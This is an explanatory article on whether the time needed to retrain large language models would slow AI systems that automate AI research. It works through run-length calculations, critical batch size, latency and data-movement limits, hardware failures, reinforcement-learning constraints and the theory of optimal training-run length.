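# Retraining Time as a Brake on AI Systems That Improve AI Software

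## How a training run fits into AI improving AI

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training is the calculation that sets them. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. That delay matters to a debate about how fast AI could advance once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Such systems might find better training methods very quickly, but a better method has no effect until someone trains a model with it. If each round of improvement requires a training run of several months, progress could be considerably slower than the speed of the AI systems' research would suggest. The size of the slowdown is disputed, with estimates ranging from modest to long enough to rule out the fastest scenarios.

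### The feedback loop

AI research already runs in a loop. Researchers test new methods on small models, a developer trains a full-size model with the methods that worked, and the new model helps with the next round of research. The more of that research the model can do by itself, the more the pace of each round depends on how good the previous model was.

AI systems do part of the first step today. They write most of the code at major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They also look for better training methods without human help. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* records 153 attempts by 18 AI models at a contest to train a small language model with as little training as possible. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in about nine days. A trial on a model that small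 uses few resources, so the agent can drop a bad idea and try another.

Training a full-size model is slower and has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, the model learns to predict a very large body of data one fragment of text (a token) at a time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The result is a base model, from which a developer can build one or more released models. Post-training then trains the base model further, either by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge,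 and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge.

Engineers count training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Software efficiency is how much capability each FLOP of training produces, relative to the methods of some reference year. Multiplying a run's FLOP by its software efficiency gives its effective compute, a common stand-in for a model's capability. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the reference year's therefore counts as 10^26. Software efficiency can change a great deal. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR as saying that efficiency gains seem to make up a very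 large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

If AI systems came to do all of this research, each improvement in software might lead to further improvements, even without more chips, because better software would make the systems better researchers. People in the field call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. Forethought examines it, and an objection to it, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

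The objection that retraining would slow AI improving AI starts with the supply of chips, which developers can't expand quickly because factories and data centres take time to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or roughly a quarter more every three months. That is fast for most industries but slow compared with a cycle of AI improvement that might take weeks. With the supply of chips roughly fixed, every generation of models has to wait for its training run. Simple models of an explosion in AI progress have one step, improving the software. Forethought adds a second, retraining the AI, which has to happen before the next cycle can begin.

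The retraining lag, the time from finding an improvement to having a trained model that uses it, is usually longer than the training run itself. Suppose that runs last three months and follow one another without a break. A method found the day before a run starts is in a finished model three months later, while one found the day after the start has to wait for the next run and takes nearly six months. The average lag is then four and a half months. A new architecture generally has to wait for the next run, but some changes can be made during one. Meta adjusted its mix of data several times while pretraining its largest model of 2024, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

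### Improvements that need no new weights

A better architecture, cleaner pretraining data or a better rule for adjusting the weights takes effect only through a training run. Other improvements apply to the existing model. Forethought lists better prompting, better use of tools, programs that let a model work as an agent, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run. Retraining time doesn't slow these improvements, because the developer keeps the model it already has (quantization is a quick conversion of finished weights) and can give every automated researcher the better prompt or tool the same day. More efficient inference, the running of a finished model, also lets the developer run more copies on the same chips. When OpenAI released *GPT-6 Astra*, it updated the harness of its coding agent Codex at the same time, and the two changes together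 let the agent finish tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as with the previous model. OpenAI's figure does not separate out the harness's contribution. Fine-tuning is an intermediate case because it changes the weights, but with a far smaller run than pretraining, and Forethought includes it among the immediate improvements only with a "perhaps".

### Calculating the length of a run

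The length of a run follows from a division:

run length = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)

The part in brackets is the speed at which the whole cluster actually calculates. Chips do not reach the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, partly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOP utilization is the share of that peak they reach.

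As a rule of thumb, the training FLOP equal six times the number of parameters (another word for weights) times the number of tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule, counting only the parameters that are active for a given token. An older version, in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), uses eight instead of six because it includes calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

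Meta published nearly all the figures needed to estimate the training time of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its 2024 models. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta used up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA rates each chip at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta got about 400 trillion from each, which it reports as 41% utilization. The full cluster therefore performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and needed 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days.

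Interruptions also add to the length of a run. The chips work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. (That period is sometimes mistaken for the length of the whole run.) Useful training still filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, so the run would have taken at most 75 calendar days if all 16,384 chips had worked throughout. But Meta ran one stage on 8,192 chips, and the entire job would have taken 125 days at that size. Two months is therefore a fair round figure for the calculation, though probably a little low for the real run.

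According to the same numbers, adding chips increases total computing speed slightly less than proportionally. Each chip performed 430 trillion operations per second on the smaller cluster and 400 trillion on the larger one.

### How long frontier runs take

Developers of the strongest models seldom publish the length of a run, but two separate sets of figures allow an estimate for one 2026 model. The base model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has 35 billion active parameters and learned from 30 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase. Microsoft AI used 8,192 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, each running at about 20% of its peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. The formula gives 18 days, or 20 with time for stoppages. Microsoft AI also reports that the run spent 90.0% of its time productively and had 51 hours of overhead. If that overhead was the other 10%, the run lasted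 510 hours, or 21 days. The two estimates are close, and would be closer if the rule of six included some operations that Microsoft AI counts.

The run took only three weeks mainly because it used about a sixth of the FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, even though its utilization was only half of Meta's. In a sparse model like Microsoft's, each token passes through a small part of the network, which saves FLOP but makes it harder to keep the chips busy. When Microsoft AI moved to a design with more and smaller parts, on twice as many chips, utilization fell from 22% to about 16%, and it took a lot of engineering to bring it back to 20%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives similar values, 21% in steady running and 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included. The warm-up makes a run about a sixth longer.

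A discovery can raise software efficiency, as measured in FLOP, yet lengthen the wait for the next model. Microsoft AI tried an alternative layout that needed about 3% fewer FLOP to reach the same quality as the one it chose, but took about 22% more wall-clock time.

The table compares these two runs with three others. The GPT-4 figures come from leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The figures for Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B come from a passage quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, and those for a small 2026 model come from *EngGPT2*.

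| Model | Chips | Main pretraining run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 25,000 A100s | 90 to 100 days | leaked data |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100s | 21 days | developer's figure |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | 67 days or more | calculation |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 8,192 GB200s | about 21 days | calculation |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 | about 23 days | developer's figure |

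Only GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were near the frontier in training compute. The best evidence for the trend in training time at the frontier is a July 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. It covers the 38 language models released after 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute at release and have an estimate of training time. A linear fit to the logarithm of training time against publication date shows training time growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, the length of runs doubles about every two years. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop because runs longer than about nine months are no longer worthwhile.

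The trend toward longer training runs suggests that retraining time is not a fixed delay. Developers have accepted longer runs because they get more compute out of the same chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to training time. There is some reason to doubt that the trend has since continued at the same rate. In 2025 companies put much of their effort into post-training, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Transformer. The sample also leaves out every large model whose training time nobody could estimate.

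### From one generation to the next

A training run takes less time than the gap between model generations. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that a frontier training run took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart. Releases have since come closer together (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both date from 2026), but the time between versions is a poor guide to retraining time because a developer can also make a new release by giving an existing base model more post-training.

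Most of the time spent producing a new generation of models goes to work other than the training run, starting with experiments. A large run commits months of chip time to one recipe, so a developer wants to be sure of the recipe beforehand, according to Transformer, which cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Microsoft AI found that the apparent benefit of a new method often shrinks as models grow, so it tests each change on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it. The design of its base model went through five major versions leading up to the final run.

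After the main run, Microsoft AI trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more science, mathematics and code and with longer documents. It then trained three specialist models in parallel with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and finished with a lighter round of reinforcement learning. Testers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour in fifteen exercises. These ran alongside development, so they may not have added much time.

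Post-training can also take longer because it needs human input. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds and collected new human judgements of the model's answers in each. For the far smaller *EngGPT2*, the main run took about 23 days, training on long texts less than one, a further stage on selected data seven, and post-training around ten. The main run took a little over half of the 41-day total, although the later stages used far fewer chips.

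Automated researchers would change these proportions. A generation might take fifteen months, with twelve for experiments and other work and three for the training run. If AI did the twelve months' work ten times as fast, that work would take 1.2 months and the run would still take three, so the whole generation would go about 3.6 times as fast. The run's share of the time would rise from a fifth to nearly three quarters. Forethought points out that research on the next model can continue while the current one trains. Even with complete overlap, though, a new generation could arrive only every three months, however fast the research went, unless runs became shorter or a developer devoted chips to training several models at once.

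## The shortest time a large training run can take

A training run on a given cluster takes at least as long as its total FLOP divided by the FLOP per second the cluster achieves. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can shorten the run only by reducing the amount of computation or using the chips more efficiently. Adding chips could also shorten it, but two other limits would eventually apply. Training steps must run in sequence, so extra chips can only share the work within each step. Within a step, data must pass through the network's layers in order, and each layer takes some minimum time.

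### Steps and batches

In each training step, the chips run the current model on a batch of text, calculate the gradient (the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the model's error) and adjust the weights. The next step can't start until the weights are adjusted. A run on 20 trillion tokens with 4 million tokens in each batch takes 5 million steps. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and lets twice as many chips share each one, so the run takes about half as long.

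This works only up to a point. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, named that point the critical batch size and gave a theory of it. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and more examples improve it a lot. In a very large batch it is already almost exact, so doubling the batch doubles the work and barely improves the step. In their model,

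improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

where the noise scale measures how much the gradient varies between examples, relative to its size. A trade-off between steps and data follows:

(steps ÷ minimum steps − 1) × (data ÷ minimum data − 1) = 1

Training needs the fewest steps with enormous batches and the least data with tiny ones. The critical batch size is the minimum data divided by the minimum number of steps, and a run at that size needs twice the minimum of each. At four times the critical size, the run needs 1.25 times the minimum steps but five times the minimum data. Compared with training at the critical size, this saves 37.5% of the steps but uses 2.5 times as much computation. That could make sense for a developer with idle chips, but on a fully used cluster the run would take 2.5 times as long.

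### Splitting one step among many chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how large a run can get before the movement of data slows it down. They start from the four ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients.
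- Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices within a layer among several chips, which have to exchange partial results as they go.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. The batch travels through in small portions, so that the later chips have something to do while the first ones are still working.
- Expert parallelism puts the separate parts of a sparse model, known as experts, on different chips.

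Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list of four methods is complete. Chips can split a single matrix multiplication only along its data or its weights, and any other scheme must assign whole multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert. Very large runs do best with a mixture, because relying too heavily on one method moves more data than combining several. None of the four lets a token skip ahead to a later layer, or a step start before the previous one has finished.

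### The latency floor

Latency here means the minimum time an operation takes, however little work it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each layer as two matrix multiplications. Data pass forward through both and error signals pass back through both, so a training step contains four multiplications per layer that must happen in sequence. Calculating the changes to the weights takes further multiplications, but the chips can do those in parallel. A step therefore takes at least 4 × layers × latency.

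The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. For the tokens, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 per parameter for the best use of compute. That gives 20 × parameters ÷ batch size steps, and multiplying by the time per step gives the bound:

training time ≥ 80 × parameters × layers × latency per matrix multiplication ÷ batch size

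In tests on an NVIDIA A100 with standard software, a matrix multiplication took at least about 4.5 microseconds. Messages between chips also take microseconds, so the calculations allow 9 microseconds for both. They usually assume 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens.

A model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which means 5 million training steps. Each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the whole run takes at least 18,000 seconds, or five hours.

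No developer could come close to finishing this run in five hours. It needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from each H100, Meta's 16,384 chips would take seven months and 100,000 chips would take five weeks. Finishing in five hours would require about 17 million H100s, even if each ran as efficiently as Meta's did. For runs of this size, the number of chips limits training time long before latency does.

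The factor of 80 assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers now train on far more. Meta used 38 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, and Microsoft AI used more than 850 per active parameter for its 2026 base model. The number of steps depends on the number of tokens, so a small model trained on many tokens can have a longer minimum training time than a large one. With the same batch, depth and latency as above, the minimum would be about four hours for Meta's model and seven and a half for Microsoft's, though both runs took weeks. Microsoft's minimum is longer even though its model took a sixth of the computation.

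### How large a run fits into three months

The same formula can be used to calculate the largest run possible in a fixed time. For three months, the limit is a model of about 440 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that runs beyond roughly 10^31 FLOP are infeasible in three months, however many chips a developer buys.

Utilization starts to fall much earlier, at around 10^28 FLOP. The more chips share a calculation, the more data each has to move per operation, and the longer it waits. In their simulation of H100 clusters, utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse ones. They estimate that the fastest server-to-server links available in 2024 could raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOP.

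In the simplest version of their model, both limits grow with the square of the time allowed. So the trillion-parameter run could be shortened to a week, using about half a million H100s, before its utilization began to fall. A developer trying to go faster would run into the data-movement problem well before the five-hour latency floor.

The largest runs of 2026 are probably still below both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the largest run of late 2024 used about a hundredth of 10^28 FLOP, and expected growth of 4.2-fold a year to close that gap in about three years. Two years of such growth would bring the largest runs to around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of the compute at which utilization falls and several thousand times less than the compute at which latency makes a run infeasible. This estimate may be too high, since GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

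Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say repeatedly that these limits are rough. The largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of both depth and latency, so a threefold error in any of them changes the answer about tenfold. They think better hardware could cut latency at most tenfold, which would allow runs a hundred times as large. Batch size matters more, and in their baseline the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. With a steeper rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the compute at which utilization starts to fall rises from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Their model also leaves out chip failures and assumes that work divides evenly among experts.

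### Newer measurements of the critical batch size

Developers long estimated the critical batch size from the noise scale, which takes little compute to calculate. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, saved at various points in training. They started several separate runs from each copy, trained each run on 2 billion more tokens with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss (the model's prediction error).

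The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curve looked much the same for both models, so model size made little difference. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

A batch that is too large early in training can therefore be fine later. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch of 1,024 documents, then doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. This run took 43% fewer steps than one that kept the small batch, and its final loss was very slightly lower. A run that used 4,096 documents from the start took 75% fewer steps, and its final loss was only about 0.002 higher than with the small batch. However, these were short runs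 of a small model.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a more basic problem with the 2018 theory. In that theory, a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. But many developers now hold the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant for most of a run, and under that schedule the loss curves for different batch sizes cross, with the larger batch using data less efficiently early on and more efficiently later. For a lower target loss, both the smallest batch that can reach it and the batch that reaches it with the least data are larger. Their fits used models of up to a billion parameters.

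*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits a formula to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps. Under this formula, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data is 0.667 × tokens^0.566, regardless of model size. The number of steps then grows only as tokens^0.434, so ten times as much data needs 2.7 times as many steps. This favours parallel training, because most of the extra work in a larger run can go into larger batches.

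Other formulas differ on the exact batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × tokens^0.47, based on earlier measurements by Zhang and colleagues. The table applies several formulas to a run on 20 trillion tokens, with 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The results are long extrapolations because the formulas come from much smaller runs, and some formulas give the best batch size while others give the critical one.

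| Basis for the batch size | Batch (million tokens) | Steps | Latency floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 4 | 5 million | 5 hours |
| Plateau measured by Merrill and colleagues | 17 | 1.2 million | 1.2 hours |
| Formula of Schaipp | 23 | 890,000 | 53 minutes |
| Formula of Zhang and colleagues | 41 | 490,000 | 29 minutes |
| DeepSeek formula, as listed by Schaipp | 122 | 160,000 | 10 minutes |

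The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that optimizers that account for the curvature of the loss could greatly increase the critical batch size, but doubted whether they would ever be practical for frontier runs. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, have since tested two such optimizers, Muon and SOAP, at NVIDIA. Training with AdamW, the standard optimizer, deteriorated as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP remained stable and efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens. In one test, a sparse model with 72 billion parameters reached a lower loss with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and batches of 25 million.

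A batch of 100 million tokens would cut the five-hour floor to 12 minutes. The NVIDIA tests reached only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below a frontier run, so the advantage may shrink with scale. But the evidence since 2024 mostly suggests that the original estimate's batch of 4 million tokens was too small for runs of this length, and that the latency floor is lower than estimated.

### Failures and restarts

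A larger cluster fails more often. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) gives the standard rule that a cluster's average time between failures is one server's average divided by the number of servers. Meta's run on 16,384 chips had an interruption every 2.8 hours on average. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 27 minutes, and the 17 million chips of the five-hour run would stop every ten seconds.

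After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. If saving takes w seconds and failures come every M seconds on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about √(2wM) seconds, and saving and repeated work together take up a fraction √(2w ÷ M) of the run. If each save pauses training for ten seconds, the loss is about 4% at Meta's failure rate and 11% on 100,000 chips, not counting restart time.

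Restarts might also set a minimum training time. A run that uses twice as many chips for half as long has the same number of chip-hours, and so about the same number of failures. At Meta's failure rate, the trillion-parameter run would have about 1,800 failures. If each stopped the whole cluster for five minutes, the stops would add up to more than six days, no matter how many chips the developer used. That is far longer than the latency floor. But developers can reduce this lost time with more reliable hardware, quicker restarts, or software that replaces a failed chip without stopping the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures in clusters of a million chips to be difficult but probably manageable.

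### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a batch at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the attempts it learns from, one token at a time. A batch can contain thousands of attempts generated in parallel, but if an update needs the whole batch, it can't start until the slowest attempt finishes. The run then takes at least the number of updates multiplied by the time needed to generate the longest attempts.

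Larger batches also reduce the number of updates in reinforcement learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem and the same hardware throughout. With 128 problems per batch, the model reached the target score after 120 updates and 11.9 hours. With 1,024 problems, it needed 15 updates and 8.4 hours. With 2,048 problems, it needed 60% more attempts to reach the target, so the time rose to 14.7 hours.

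Cutting the number of updates eightfold saved only 29% of the time, because the model still had to produce and learn from the same number of attempts on the same chips. The saving came from keeping those chips busier while the model generated its attempts.

The minimum training time becomes a serious constraint when attempts are long. Even with unlimited chips, a thousand updates would take 42 days if each attempt lasted an hour, and nearly three years if each lasted a day. A thousand updates is a realistic number, since Microsoft AI used several thousand. Faster chips shorten the time the model spends writing during an attempt, but they may do little to shorten the rest if the model has to wait for a long experiment or a person's reply.

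Developers have some ways around this. Li and colleagues let the model keep generating during training, so unfinished attempts don't delay the next update. But training then uses attempts that an older version of the model began, and these can be less informative. Harder tasks may also allow larger batches. McCandlish and colleagues predicted a larger noise scale for complex reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 used batches of more than a million time steps. If developers increasingly rely on long tasks, this stage seems more likely than pretraining to reach a limit that extra chips can't remove.

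### Fewer steps or cheaper steps

Some efficiency gains reduce the number of steps. Better data can do this if the model reaches the same capability with fewer tokens. A better optimizer can also do it. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), a model with a billion parameters reached a given loss in fewer steps and less wall-clock time with Muon than with AdamW. An optimizer that works with larger batches reduces the steps further, though larger batches alone don't reduce the FLOP. Merrill and colleagues saved 43% of steps by using larger batches, but this would shorten a run only if the developer had more chips to use on each step or if the larger batches kept the existing chips busier.

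Other gains, such as those from sparse models, lower-precision arithmetic and better utilization, reduce the computing resources needed for each step but not the number of steps. Making a model shallower may not save any FLOP, but it shortens the sequence of operations within each step and so lowers the latency floor.

While chips are the limit, a gain shortens the run in proportion to the total chip time it saves. Halving the number of tokens and halving the computation per token both halve the run time. The two kinds of gain would differ in effect only after very large improvements. On 100,000 H100s, the trillion-parameter run takes 35 days, and latency sets a minimum of five hours. Computation per step would therefore have to fall by a factor of about 170 before further reductions stopped shortening the run, though data movement would become a problem somewhat earlier. Gains that reduce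 the number of steps lower both the run time and the minimum.

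## How long to train when algorithms and hardware keep improving

On a given cluster, a longer run gives a developer more FLOP but commits it to older methods. A competitor that starts later can use better methods, and perhaps better chips, and may release a stronger model on the same day despite training for less time. A run therefore has a best length, which gets shorter as progress gets faster. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated that this length is one divided by the growth rate of whatever improves while the developer waits.

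### The deadline calculation

Suppose a developer with a fixed budget needs a finished model by a certain date. On the day the run starts, it buys its chips and settles on its methods, and it keeps both until the deadline. If S is the start, T the deadline and g the growth rate, then

effective compute = quality at the start × time left = Q × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where Q is the quality of the available chips and methods at time zero. A later start raises the quality but leaves less time. Differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives

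Q × e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

and the bracket is zero when T − S = 1/g.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. Suppose quality improves by 10% a month. With 20 months left, waiting one month loses 5% of the training time and gains 10% in quality, so the developer should wait. The loss and the gain are equal with ten months left. With five months left, waiting would lose 20% of the training time for the same 10% gain, so the developer should already have started.

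The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so the best length is 1.44 times the doubling time. If quality doubles every year, the best run lasts about 17 months. During a run of the best length, the methods available elsewhere improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7, whether progress is fast or slow. The finished model's methods are therefore about 2.7 times behind the newest ones on the day of release.

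A run that misses the best length by a moderate amount loses little effective compute. A run half as long as the best one reaches 82% of its effective compute, and a run twice as long reaches 74%. The figure falls to 41% for a run three times as long and to 25% for a run a tenth as long. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out very long runs than for choosing between, say, four months and six.

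The idea is older than large AI models. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when an astronomer with a big calculation should buy a computer, if computers double in speed every 18 months. They fixed the amount of work rather than the deadline, and looked for the earliest finish. If the job would take less than about 26 months (18 ÷ ln 2) on a current machine, the astronomer should start at once. If it would take longer, the astronomer should wait until a new machine can do it in 26 months. For a job that would take about 41 months on a current machine, the best wait is a year, and the job finishes three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

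This version of the problem matters because AI developers rarely have a fixed deadline. A developer that wants to reach a certain level of capability as soon as possible would also never choose a run longer than 1/g.

### Results for different growth rates

Sevilla and colleagues took their growth rates from earlier studies. Computing power per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years, which gives g = 0.28 a year. The compute used in large runs had doubled every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31 a year, and subtracting hardware's contribution leaves 1.03 for rising budgets. For software, they used a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or 0.54 a year. Rates add when several things improve at once, so hardware and software together improve at 0.82 a year, and the best training length is 1.2 years.

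| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | no | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | no | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, software and budgets | yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | no | 6.5 months |

Older copies of the article give 2.5 months for the last case, an error that Sevilla and colleagues corrected in 2023.

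Rising budgets are a reason to wait only if the developer must spend all its money at the start. If it can buy more chips during the run, it benefits from a growing budget anyway, and the best training length returns to 3.6 years, the figure when only hardware improvement is considered.

Software progress changes this result, as Sevilla and colleagues found when they added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. In that case the developer adds chips as money comes in but keeps the methods it started with. If h, b and s are the growth rates of hardware, budgets and software, the best length L satisfies

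(1 + s ÷ (b + h)) × h × L + (s × b ÷ (b + h)²) × (e^((b + h) × L) − 1) = 1

which has only a numerical solution. The best length is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and software without rising budgets, because much of the computing now happens late in the run, on chips that arrived after the start. A short delay loses only the work of the original, smaller cluster, yet it improves the methods that every chip will use.

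Adding new chips to a run may be harder than the equation assumes. A commenter on a forum copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that a new generation of chips usually differs in memory, number formats and connection speeds as well as overall speed. The best network shape then changes too, and a model that trained stably on the old chips may become unstable at the lower precision that makes the new ones fast.

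Sevilla and colleagues treat all their figures as upper limits. Progress is uncertain, so developers have a reason to avoid long commitments. Long runs also suffer from breakdowns and bugs. A developer that rents chips has an even stronger reason to wait, because it can briefly rent a very large number just before the deadline. The formula doesn't apply to that case, although the limits on parallel training do.

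### Newer estimates

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with more recent data. It estimated that software efficiency grew threefold a year (interval 2 to 6) and hardware performance per dollar grew 1.35-fold. The corresponding rates, ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, add up to 1.40 per year, so the limit on run length is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2). If run lengths kept growing at their recent pace, they would reach this limit around May 2027, though any date between August 2025 and September 2029 is plausible. After that, developers could maintain the growth in training compute only by adding chips faster.

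Epoch AI left out rising budgets because developers can add new chips partway through a run. The equation from May 2026 suggests that this reasoning was too simple. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. With that figure and the 2025 rates for software and hardware, the equation gives a training time of about 6.4 months instead of 8.6.

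The largest uncertainty is the speed of software progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate for hardware, 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Combining that rate with Ho's best guess shortens the limit to 4.4 months. With the same hardware rate, the limit is 11 months if software progress is twofold a year and 2.8 months if it is fiftyfold.

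There are good reasons to think 4.4 months is too short, because g should include only what a developer gains by waiting, and Ho's estimate seems to include other gains. It covers post-training as well as pretraining, and a developer can apply a new post-training method after a long pretraining run as easily as after a short one. Some of the measured progress may also come from scale. Ho cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer gets that kind of gain by training a larger model, not by postponing the run. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which developers can sometimes introduce during a run, as Meta did.

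### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, compared the theory with past training runs. It came out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students. The project began with 746 runs from Epoch AI's data, but only 95 had enough information, mostly because developers hadn't reported how long the others took.

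The longest of these runs took place in 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. The post, which used a faster rate of software progress than the original article, gave limits of 42.6 months for hardware alone, 9.96 with software, 9.12 with rising budgets and 5.4 with both. The six-month run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit, and was slightly shorter than the corrected limit of 6.5 months in the table above.

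The data fit the reasoning behind the limits much less well. If developers were weighing training time against better hardware, they would have bought recent chips, yet the average run used a chip model released 2.54 years earlier. As a result, developers got about half the computing power per dollar that they could have had. Within a given year, longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips, since their developers bought them earlier. This pattern appeared only in 2016, a year with only four runs. Longer runs also got far more computation per dollar than shorter ones, which suggests that most developers could have gained by training for longer.

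In conversations, people in EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, gave similar evidence. They said that new hardware arrives in large jumps that are hard to predict, and that researchers seldom plan around it. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the theory doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and with 85% confidence that it won't in the future.

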